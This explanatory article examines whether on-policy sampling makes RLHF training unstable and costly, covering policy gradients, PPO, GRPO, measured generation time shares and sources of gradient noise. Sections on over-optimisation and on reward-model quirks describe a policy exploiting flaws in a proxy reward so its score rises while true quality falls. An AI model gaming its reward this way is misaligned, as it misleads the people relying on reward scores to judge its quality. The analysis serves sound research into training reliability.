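# Does On-Policy Sampling Make RLHF Training Unstable and Expensive?

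## What is on-policy sampling, and why does RLHF use it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn its GPT-3 models into InstructGPT and, later that year, to train ChatGPT. It usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses. They then collect people's comparisons between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. In the third stage, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

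In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and each response it writes during training is called a rollout. Training is on-policy when every rollout comes from exactly the current version of the model. Each update changes the model, so strictly on-policy training needs new rollouts after every update. A common complaint is that this resampling makes RLHF unstable and expensive. Judging that complaint requires knowing what the sampling is for and what is meant by "unstable" and "expensive", since people use these words for several different things.

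### One training step

InstructGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI published the settings of its training run in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each step starts with a prompt $x$, one of about 31,000 that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, generates a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to the policy's own probabilities. The reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network, takes in the prompt and the whole response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$.

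That number is a prediction of human taste. OpenAI's labellers had ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and for every pair the training of the reward model minimised

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would be predicting a divided opinion.

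If the score were all that counted, the policy could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The training software therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\theta\right],\qquad \ell_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

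The average of $\ell_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of $\pi_\theta$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

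The last step is to update the weights. OpenAI sampled 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, which took about 500 rounds, and each prompt came up about eight times.

### The policy gradient

To improve $J$, the optimiser needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. Fix one prompt and write $R(x,y)$ for everything inside the square brackets. The objective is then a sum over all possible responses, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ for any positive function, its gradient is

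$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

(Strictly, $R$ also depends on $\theta$ through the KL term. The extra piece is $-\beta\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta$, and since probabilities always add up to 1, it is zero.)

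No computer can add up this sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of a hundred tokens. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the sum by drawing a few responses, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The mathematical reason for on-policy sampling is that each term in the sum is weighted by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the response's probability under the current model, so a plain average is correct only if the current model wrote the responses.

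A toy example shows how sampling from an older model can push an update in the wrong direction. Suppose a model can give only two responses, A with reward 2 and B with reward 1, and currently gives A 90% of the time. Its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so the true gradient is 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the update should make A more likely. If the responses instead come from an older version that gave A and B equally often, the same average is 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.35, and the update makes the better response less likely. Multiplying each term by its importance ratio corrects this. The ratio is the probability of the response under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Here the ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which restores the gradient to 0.09.

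Even with fresh samples, the gradient estimate is noisy because it rests on a small number of random responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this high variance as a common problem of plain policy gradients. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, for instance the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that the KL piece vanished above. Again, this holds only if the current model wrote the responses. In the toy case, a baseline of 1.5 changes the stale estimate from −0.35 to 0.25, which has the right sign but is nearly three times the right size.

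Sampling from the current model also has a practical benefit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers to mathematics questions. One used answers from the starting model, and the other used answers from the model as it stood at that point in training. The two did equally well early on, but the version with current answers later did clearly better, as one would expect if the starting model's answers resemble the trained model's less and less. The reward was based on correctness, so the result shows the benefit for checkable tasks and only suggests it for human preferences.

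### PPO and the reuse of a batch

Throwing a batch away after one update is wasteful, and the best-known algorithm for RLHF exists largely to avoid doing so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that several plain policy-gradient steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm, PPO, takes several steps but limits how much each batch can change the policy. For token $t$ of a response, let

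$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

be the importance ratio, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the version that wrote the batch, and let $A_t$ be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Say $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10% when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the updates may raise that probability, but past 12% the expression goes flat and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the same happens below 8%. A token that has moved the wrong way, such as a good one that has become less likely, keeps its full gradient, because the minimum then selects the unclipped term. This is a cheap approximation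 of a trust region, a limit on how far one round of updates may move the model.

The limit made a large difference in the original experiments, which used seven simulated robotics tasks and no language models. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Without clipping or any other penalty, it averaged −0.39, worse than random, though the average was negative only because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. These runs also reused data heavily, making ten passes over each batch of 2,048 time steps in minibatches of 64, or 320 updates per batch.

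PPO gets its advantages from a learned value function, a further network that predicts, at every token, the reward still to come. Write $V_t$ for that prediction and $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ (the KL penalty at each token, plus the reward model's score at the last one). The quantity $\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, and the advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from there on,

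$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

When $\lambda=0$, the advantage estimate depends entirely on the value function, so the value function's errors bias it. Setting $\lambda=1$ cancels the predictions after token $t$ and uses the actual reward instead, which removes that bias but makes the estimate noisier.

RLHF with PPO is often slightly off-policy. OpenAI split each InstructGPT batch of 512 into eight minibatches and made one update on each. Only the first update was exactly on-policy. By the eighth, the model was already seven updates past the version that generated the responses. Lambert gives one to four updates per batch as common practice, and describes this family of algorithms as on-policy in derivation but slightly off-policy in use. Some teams make only one update per batch, as in the PPO experiments of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Every probability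 ratio then equals 1 at the time of the update, provided the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities. Clipping, which is a safeguard for training on stale data, therefore has no effect, and PPO reduces to a policy gradient with a learned baseline.

### GRPO and the group average

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops its value function. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$, shared by all its tokens, is

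$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.

DeepSeek used groups of 64 answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 16 of the 64 are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 7.9. If all 64 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same reward, and some later variants leave it out.

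GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, where it estimates the divergence at each token as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)-1$, which is never negative. GRPO allows more than one update after each round of sampling, but DeepSeek made only one, so this run was on-policy by design.

### From on-policy to offline

Online and offline refer to whether the model samples at all during training, while on-policy and off-policy refer to which model wrote the responses. Both distinctions fit on one scale, from the freshest data to the oldest.

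| Position | Who wrote the responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online, on-policy | The current version of the model | GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, with one update per batch |
| Online, slightly off-policy | A version a few updates old | PPO for InstructGPT, with eight updates per batch |
| Online, further off-policy | An older version, still sampling while training goes on | Asynchronous training, which runs the two jobs side by side |
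| Offline, off-policy | The starting model, another model or people, all before training began | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed set of comparisons |

Offline responses sampled from the starting model are on-policy for the first update and grow staler with each later one. Many writers also say "on-policy" when they mean "online". The difference matters for the complaint that on-policy sampling makes RLHF unstable and expensive, because a result about methods that never sample during training doesn't establish what happens to a method whose samples are eight updates old.

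### Where the reward comes from

The policy gradient does not depend on how the reward is produced. In RLHF proper, the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Since 2024, developers have also trained language models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes preference rewards as the dominant tool for alignment and verifiable rewards as the way to improve step-by-step reasoning. Some training runs mix the two approaches. DeepSeek's GRPO run, for example, used a learned reward model trained on labels that came from checking answers.

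Much of the recent research on sampling uses verifiable rewards, and some of its findings transfer to RLHF better than others. Findings about how stale responses affect the gradient should transfer fairly well, since the formula is the same. Findings about cost should transfer less well, because reasoning models generate much longer responses. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's responses at about 1,000 tokens, while reasoning models, by Lambert's figures, can need from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for one answer, so sampling is a far larger share of the work. Training on verifiable rewards also often omits the KL penalty, and checking a mathematical answer doesn't involve the uncertainty of judging taste with a reward model.

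### Four meanings of "unstable"

Collapse, the most dramatic of the four, is a sharp fall in reward or response quality within a single run, with no recovery. In the PPO experiments of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, one pass over the prompts worked well, while training for up to three passes brought no gain and occasionally made the run collapse. The reward curve is a poor warning of such trouble, and Zheng and colleagues found it more informative to watch response length, the KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity (roughly, how unsure the model is of its next token).

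A second complaint is that two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can produce models of different quality, so Lambert advises running several seeds of the best configurations. Measuring these differences takes care because the tests are noisy too. When the team behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, repeated its evaluations on unchanged models, scores had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on the science benchmark GPQA and 0.25 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. A one-point gap between two seeds on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

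Sensitivity to settings is a separate problem, in which a method trains well at one learning rate or penalty strength and badly at a nearby one. Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's sensitivity in language tasks to sparse rewards and inefficient exploration. By contrast, the runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges, although the largest reward models worked better with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05).

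Over-optimisation can happen in a run that looks perfectly healthy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which more reward from the proxy, here the reward model, strictly lowers the true reward. The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges, used its verdicts to train smaller proxy reward models, and then optimised a policy against the proxies. As training went on, the proxy's score kept climbing while the judge's score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the judge's score followed

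$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d),$$

which peaks at $\log d=\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1$. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, without raising the judge's score attainable at a given distance, though the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanging model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. So optimising an imperfect reward hard enough leads to over-optimisation even if the policy never updates on its own samples.

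### Time, computation and memory

"Expensive" is also imprecise, since it can refer to elapsed time or to computation, which is the number of processors multiplied by the time they run. Lambert quotes figures from Olmo 3 that show how much the two can differ. The team compared four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning in parallel, using 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for each, for 36 hours. It later continued its best run of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards for 21 days on 224 GPUs. The reinforcement learning took 14 times as long but used only about three times the computation, 4,704 GPU-days against 1,536. Part of such gaps generally comes from waiting, because most of the processors may sit idle if a batch cannot proceed until its longest response is complete.

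Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. A method that is sensitive to its settings therefore takes a lot of computation overall, even if each run takes little.

Memory use depends mostly on how many networks must be loaded at once. PPO needs four: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Zheng and colleagues cite this as one reason PPO is hard to scale up. OpenAI kept the reward model and the value function at 6 billion parameters each even when the policy had 175 billion. More often the value function is about as large as the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes this in explaining why DeepSeek chose GRPO, which has no value function. A program that checks answers can also replace the reward model, and a run without a KL penalty doesn't need the reference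 policy. With all three removed, only the policy remains, and it is the only one of the four networks that generates samples.

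## How much of the cost of RLHF comes from sampling?

In published timings, generation (the stage in which the policy writes its responses) takes from a third to more than nine tenths of the time in a training step. Response length explains much of that range, and software quality explains much of the rest.

### Why generation is slow

A language model has to write a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can read all the tokens of a finished response at once. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 passes through the network to write, one pass to score, and one forward and one backward pass to train on.

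Those 1,000 passes also use the hardware inefficiently. For each pass, the GPUs must read all the model's weights from memory (16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each), along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens. For a single token, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits the speed. Generating many responses at once is more efficient because they share each read of the weights. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*. A single response took 15.4 milliseconds per token. Generating one token for each of 128 responses took 24.4 milliseconds, about 1.6 times as long for 128 times the output.

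This advantage shrinks as responses finish, because they differ in length and the update has to wait for the longest. On the mathematics problems that Zhao and colleagues used, about 11% of responses ran past 8,000 tokens and 2% past 16,000, so a batch of 128 would usually contain two or three that passed 16,000. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, each GPU did 13.7 trillion operations per second early in the batch and 0.11 trillion near the end. Depending on the limit, the GPUs spent between 46% and 82% of the generation time on the last remaining response. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 64 GPUs, where the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage. Short chat responses, like those of InstructGPT, leave much less room for such delays.

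### Measured shares of a training step

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed timings for RLHF proper in *OpenRLHF*. They ran PPO with a learned reward model on Llama 2 models and compared their own software with DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier Microsoft package. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot with online DPO, which samples two responses to each prompt, uses a reward model to pick the better one and trains on the comparison. Both He and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used GRPO on mathematics or coding tasks with checkable answers.

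| Source | Model and task | Hardware | Generation's share of step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, DeepSpeed-Chat | Llama 2 7B, reward model | 16 A800s | 69% |
| Hu and colleagues, DeepSpeed-Chat | Llama 2 70B, reward model | 32 A800s | 33% |
| Hu and colleagues, OpenRLHF | Llama 2 7B, reward model | 16 A800s | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues, OpenRLHF | Llama 2 70B, reward model | 32 A800s | 50% |
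| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, reward model, up to 1,024 tokens | 8 H100s | 39% |
| He and colleagues | 32B models, code and mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | GPU type not named | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 8 A40s | 64–82%, rising with the limit |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics, up to 24,000 tokens | 8 H100s | 78% |

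Once He and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, generation took more than 95% of the time. Other estimates for the standard four-network set-up vary. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68.4% of the time, but *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which generation and policy training together took only 58.9%. The other networks and stages took the remaining 41%.

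Generation can be faster and still take up a larger share of each training step. With the 70-billion-parameter model, OpenRLHF generated the responses in 2,253 seconds, while DeepSpeed-Chat took 3,473. Generation's share was still larger in OpenRLHF because the rest of the step was about three times as fast.

### A worked time budget

If generation takes a fraction $g$ of a step and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

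$$S=\frac{1}{(1-g)+g/k}.$$

In the run by Zhao and colleagues on the eight H100s, a step took 172.5 seconds, of which generation took 134.3 and everything else 38.2. Doubling the speed of generation would cut the step to 105.4 seconds, making it 1.64 times as fast. Eliminating generation time would make the step 4.5 times as fast, which is the most a method without sampling could gain if its other work stayed the same. These figures may slightly overstate generation's usual share, since Zhao and colleagues averaged only over steps in which at least one response hit the limit.

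Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot training run divided its time very differently, with 21 seconds per step for generation and 33 for training. Doubling the speed of generation would make the whole step only 1.24 times as fast, compared with 1.44 times for doubling the speed of training. In a run like this, with short responses and a good inference engine, speeding up training helps more.

### The costs that are not sampling

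Most of the memory goes to the networks being trained. As Sheng and colleagues explain, the reference policy and the reward model never change, so only their weights need to be in memory. The policy and the value function are trained, so they also need memory for their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. At the numerical precisions that Lu and Luo (2025) used in *Periodic Asynchrony*, a frozen network with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes and one being trained takes 98. Four networks of that size would need 224 gigabytes, not counting the KV cache. The value function, which GRPO drops, would account for 98 of those gigabytes.

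This also slows sampling indirectly. Hu and colleagues point out that when all four networks share the same GPUs, too little memory remains for large generation batches, and small batches waste the memory traffic described above. The value function and the other networks therefore account for some of the time that a profile records under "generation".

In the 70-billion-parameter OpenRLHF run, training the policy and the value function took 40% of the time, scoring the responses took 7%, and copying the new weights into the generation software took 2.5%. Of these, the copying counts as part of sampling, because it would be unnecessary if the model never generated responses during training. Sheng and colleagues report that copying can take up to 36.4% of a step for a 70-billion-parameter model, whose 140 gigabytes of weights must move every step if training and generation run on separate devices.

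The update itself also leaves room for savings. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, reduce its cost by training on only the first part of each response. They draw a random cutoff $H$ for each response and estimate the gradient as

$$\hat G=\sum_{t\le H}\frac{1}{\xi_t}\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\xi_t$ is the probability that the cutoff falls at or after token $t$. A token that survives a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it does, so the average over cutoffs equals the gradient for the full response. The price is a noisier estimate. To limit the noise, the method keeps tokens more often where the final reward is still uncertain.

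Hwang and Kim trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, their update took 1.77 seconds, compared with 3.23 seconds for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on whole responses. At 4,096 tokens, the updates took 2.39 and 7.78 seconds, with almost the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark (86.4% and 86.6%). Peak memory fell by 15–17%. These timings exclude generation, so the percentage saving on a whole step is smaller. In the H100 budget above, making both the update and scoring instant would make the step only 1.28 times as fast.

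### Making fresh samples cheaper

All four of the following approaches can speed up training while every rollout still comes from the current model.

**Faster inference engines.** Early RLHF code often generated responses with the same library that trained the model. Specialised engines such as vLLM are much faster. They manage the KV cache so that more responses fit in memory, and they add a waiting prompt to the batch as soon as another response finishes. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM generated text 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers library with a 7-billion-parameter model and 128-token responses, and that the gap widened with model size. Hu and colleagues cut generation time for a 13-billion-parameter model from 1,147 seconds to 372 on the same number of GPUs, largely by using vLLM.

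**Better parallelism for long responses.** A cluster can hold many copies of a model, each on a few GPUs, or fewer copies, each on more GPUs. Zhao and colleagues found that spreading each copy over eight GPUs instead of two cut the time per token by 37% for a single response, but raised it by 26% for a batch of 128, because the GPUs had to exchange more data. Their system, PAT, therefore starts with many copies on a few GPUs each and merges them once only a few long responses remain. Restarting the engine to merge them took 59 seconds in one test, while PAT's method of moving only the necessary data took 5.5 seconds. On the H100s, PAT reduced generation from 134.3 to 87.9 seconds and made the whole step 1.37 times as fast. The speedup was smaller on the A40s, which have slower connections, at 1.05 to 1.27 times.

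*RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of idle processors more directly by using serverless computing, in which a user pays for processors only while a task needs them. The system groups prompts that should get responses of similar length, so that a group with short responses can finish early and release its GPUs. In a PPO run on school mathematics, about 70% of response lengths changed by no more than 50 tokens from one pass over the data to the next, so the length of the previous response to a prompt is a good guide to the length of the next. The system also processes each prompt once and shares the result among all its responses. Without this sharing, a GRPO run with four responses per prompt spent about 22% of its GPU time repeating prompt computation. In tests with mathematics, science and coding tasks, training was up to 1.35 times as fast and used up to 44.8%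 less GPU time.

**Earlier rollouts as drafts.** In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass. It accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves its distribution over responses unchanged. The guesses usually come from a smaller model, but He and colleagues' system, RhymeRL, takes them from the previous responses to the same prompt. It finds the last few generated tokens in those responses and proposes the tokens that followed. The first guess is two tokens long. Each time the model accepts a whole guess, the next one is two tokens longer, up to 32, and after any rejection the length returns to two. In a simulation on recorded responses, 93% of tokens in mathematics and 75% in code could come from the previous round. Generation became up to 1.86 times as fast.

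The complete RhymeRL system reached 2.6 times the throughput of verl, the open-source software that grew out of HybridFlow. Both systems trained on rollouts one step old, so the comparison doesn't test fresh sampling. The drafts would also work with fresh weights, but only when prompts repeat. He and colleagues describe runs of 50–100 passes over the data. InstructGPT's training used each prompt about eight times, so it would have had fewer useful drafts, and a run with one pass over its prompts would have none.

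**Overlap inside one step.** Lu and Luo make use of the fact that a batch's gradient is a sum over responses, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Their system starts computing gradients for finished responses while the others are still in progress, but changes the weights only after the last response has contributed. Every response therefore comes from the same, current model, and the update is the same as if the two stages had run in turn. The step time falls from the sum of the two stages to roughly the longer one, so the speed-up is

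$$\frac{T_{\text{gen}}+T_{\text{train}}}{\max(T_{\text{gen}},T_{\text{train}})}\le 2,$$

with the full factor of 2 only when the stages take equally long. On mathematics with verifiable rewards, Lu and Luo measured 1.92 times the throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei processors, and 1.28 times for a 32-billion-parameter model on 48. In the chatbot run, overlap could at best reduce the step from 54 seconds to 33. It would help less in the H100 run, where generation dominates, and would need extra hardware there because both stages use the same GPUs.

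### Sampling or its implementation?

Sampling's share of training time depends heavily on the implementation. In a preliminary test for the chatbot run, Noukhovitch and colleagues found the transformers library about 20 times slower than vLLM. At that speed, generation would have taken about 420 seconds instead of 21, raising its share of the step from 39% to about 93% with the same model, algorithm and prompts.

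Generation's share of that run also depends on whether it is measured in elapsed time or GPU time. The run used one GPU for generation and seven for training, and each group sat idle while the other worked. A 54-second step on eight GPUs uses 432 GPU-seconds. If the GPUs were busy throughout their own stage, generation used 21 of these, training used 231, and the remaining 180 were idle. Generation therefore took 39% of the elapsed time but only 5% of the GPU time, while 42% of the GPU time was idle. Running both stages on all eight GPUs would avoid most of this idle time, but it would require switching between stages and fitting more into memory.

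Better engineering cannot remove all of the delay, because the tokens of the longest response must still be generated in order. At the best single-response speed that Zhao and colleagues measured for the 8-billion-parameter model, 9.64 milliseconds per token, a response of 1,000 tokens takes about 10 seconds and one of 16,000 takes about 154, however many GPUs work on the other responses. Drafts can reduce these times by producing several tokens per pass. Developers generating a fixed dataset wait for long responses only once, at the end. On-policy training repeats this wait before every update unless developers accept slightly older samples. Over 500 rounds, about as many as InstructGPT had, the minimum wait at that speed is 80 minutes for responses of 1,000 tokens and 21 hours for responses of 16,000.

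## What is the case that sampling causes the instability?

The claim that sampling causes instability has to explain how learning from its own fresh responses makes a model's progress erratic, because researchers can't measure this effect directly, as they can measure the time sampling takes. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most common explanation, which is that on-policy methods estimate their gradients with high variance, and the noise makes training unstable. Two other mechanisms strengthen the case. A model that learns from its own output may reinforce whatever it already does most, and as its output changes, it may start writing responses that the reward model cannot score reliably.

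### Noisy gradient estimates

Suppose a model can give only two responses to a prompt. The good one earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.1, while the bad one earns 0. The model's only parameter is the logit, or log-odds, of the good response. A single sample gives a gradient estimate of 0.9 if it is the good response and 0 if it is the bad one. The mean and standard deviation of this estimate are

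$$0.1\times 0.9=0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9^2-0.09^2}=0.27,$$

so the noise is three times as large as the signal. Averaging 64 samples reduces the standard deviation to about 0.034, which makes the estimate usable. Rarer successes are noisier. If the good response has probability $p$, the ratio of noise to signal in one sample is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 32 when $p=0.001$. At that probability, 94% of batches of 64 contain no good response and teach the model nothing.

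Noise by itself mostly slows training down, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that a large update based on a noisy gradient can destroy the model. On-policy sampling makes it harder to recover from a bad update because the damaged model generates the next batch, whereas a fixed dataset would be unaffected. If the model no longer produces any good responses, it gets no reward to guide its recovery.

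However, the noise does not come from the freshness of the samples, and responses from an older model often add to it. Say an older version gave the good response a probability of only 0.01. The importance ratio is then 10, so a single sample gives an estimate of 9 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 0.09, but the standard deviation rises from 0.27 to 0.90. (An older version that favoured the good response would give a less noisy estimate, but training usually makes good responses more likely over time.)

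The noise also depends on parts of the algorithm unrelated to which model generated the responses, so two algorithms can train on the same samples with very different amounts of noise. With a baseline of 0.9 in the example, the good response gives 0.1 × 0.9 and the bad one gives −0.9 × −0.1. Both equal 0.09, so there is no noise. No single baseline could remove all the noise for a real model with billions of weights, and the more usual baseline, the average reward of 0.1, only lowers the standard deviation in the example to 0.24.

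*S2T-RLHF* (2026) attributes the high variance to the reward, which is a single number for the whole response and so gives little information about any individual token. A second toy model illustrates the size of this effect. A response consists of 100 coin flips, each with its own logit, and the reward is 1 if the first flip is heads and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is 0.25 for the first logit and 0 for the other 99, but whenever the reward is 1, a single sample pushes all 99 irrelevant logits up or down. The typical size of this combined error is $\sqrt{99\times 0.125}\approx 3.5$, about 14 times the true gradient. Rewarding each flip separately would remove this error, even with the same on-policy samples.

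### Learning from a narrowing output

Now suppose both responses earn a reward of 1 and start out equally likely. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled response more likely. The updates cancel on average, but one response will get ahead by chance, and the model will then sample it more often. The variance of each update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the updates get smaller on average as one response takes over. The model can then keep sampling mostly that response for a long time, even though both earn the same reward. In a realistic case, the model could lose a better response in the same way, because it cannot learn from a response it has stopped sampling.

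In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a 355-million-parameter chatbot to reply to Reddit comments. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores: fluency, safety, engagement, the probability of upvotes, and how distinctive the reply's words were. PPO raised the total from 2.93 to 3.06, but the average reply length fell from 14.7 to 5.8, and the share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.609 to 0.031. The model answered very different comments with lines such as "I'm not sure what you mean." An offline method trained for the same reward scored 3.28, with 0.707 of three-word sequences unique, so a policy with higher reward and more varied replies existed, and PPO did not reach it.

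This evidence has two weaknesses. Baheti and colleagues reused PPO settings from a different task without retuning them. The reward also favored the generic replies. Fluency and safety scores rose to 0.97 and 0.96, and the score for distinctive words rose from 0.26 to 0.43 even as the replies became more alike, because that score measured each reply separately.

The training objective can also narrow a model's output by itself. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective makes the higher-reward response $e^{0.1/0.02}\approx 148$ times as likely as the other. A method that reached this optimum without sampling would end up just as narrow. On-policy sampling adds accidental narrowing, which a baseline can also counteract. When both responses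 receive a reward of 1, subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, makes every update zero.

### Responses the reward model has never seen

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reward model assigns inaccurate rewards to inputs unlike those it trained on, because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons.

On-policy sampling can amplify the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model overrates a quirk that appears in one of every 1,000 responses from the starting model. In batches of 512, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the quirk will at first turn up about once every two batches. Each time, the update makes it more likely, so later batches contain more of it. In a fixed dataset, the quirk would stay at one in 1,000 however much the policy changed.

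*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training a family of reasoning models, gives some practical support. It describes reinforcement learning for long reasoning as generally prone to early collapse, and says the problem is worse in RLHF, where a model supplies the reward and its scores may be noisy or out of distribution. However, this comparison is between types of reward, and the paper recommends preventing early collapse with a KL penalty, which still allows on-policy sampling.

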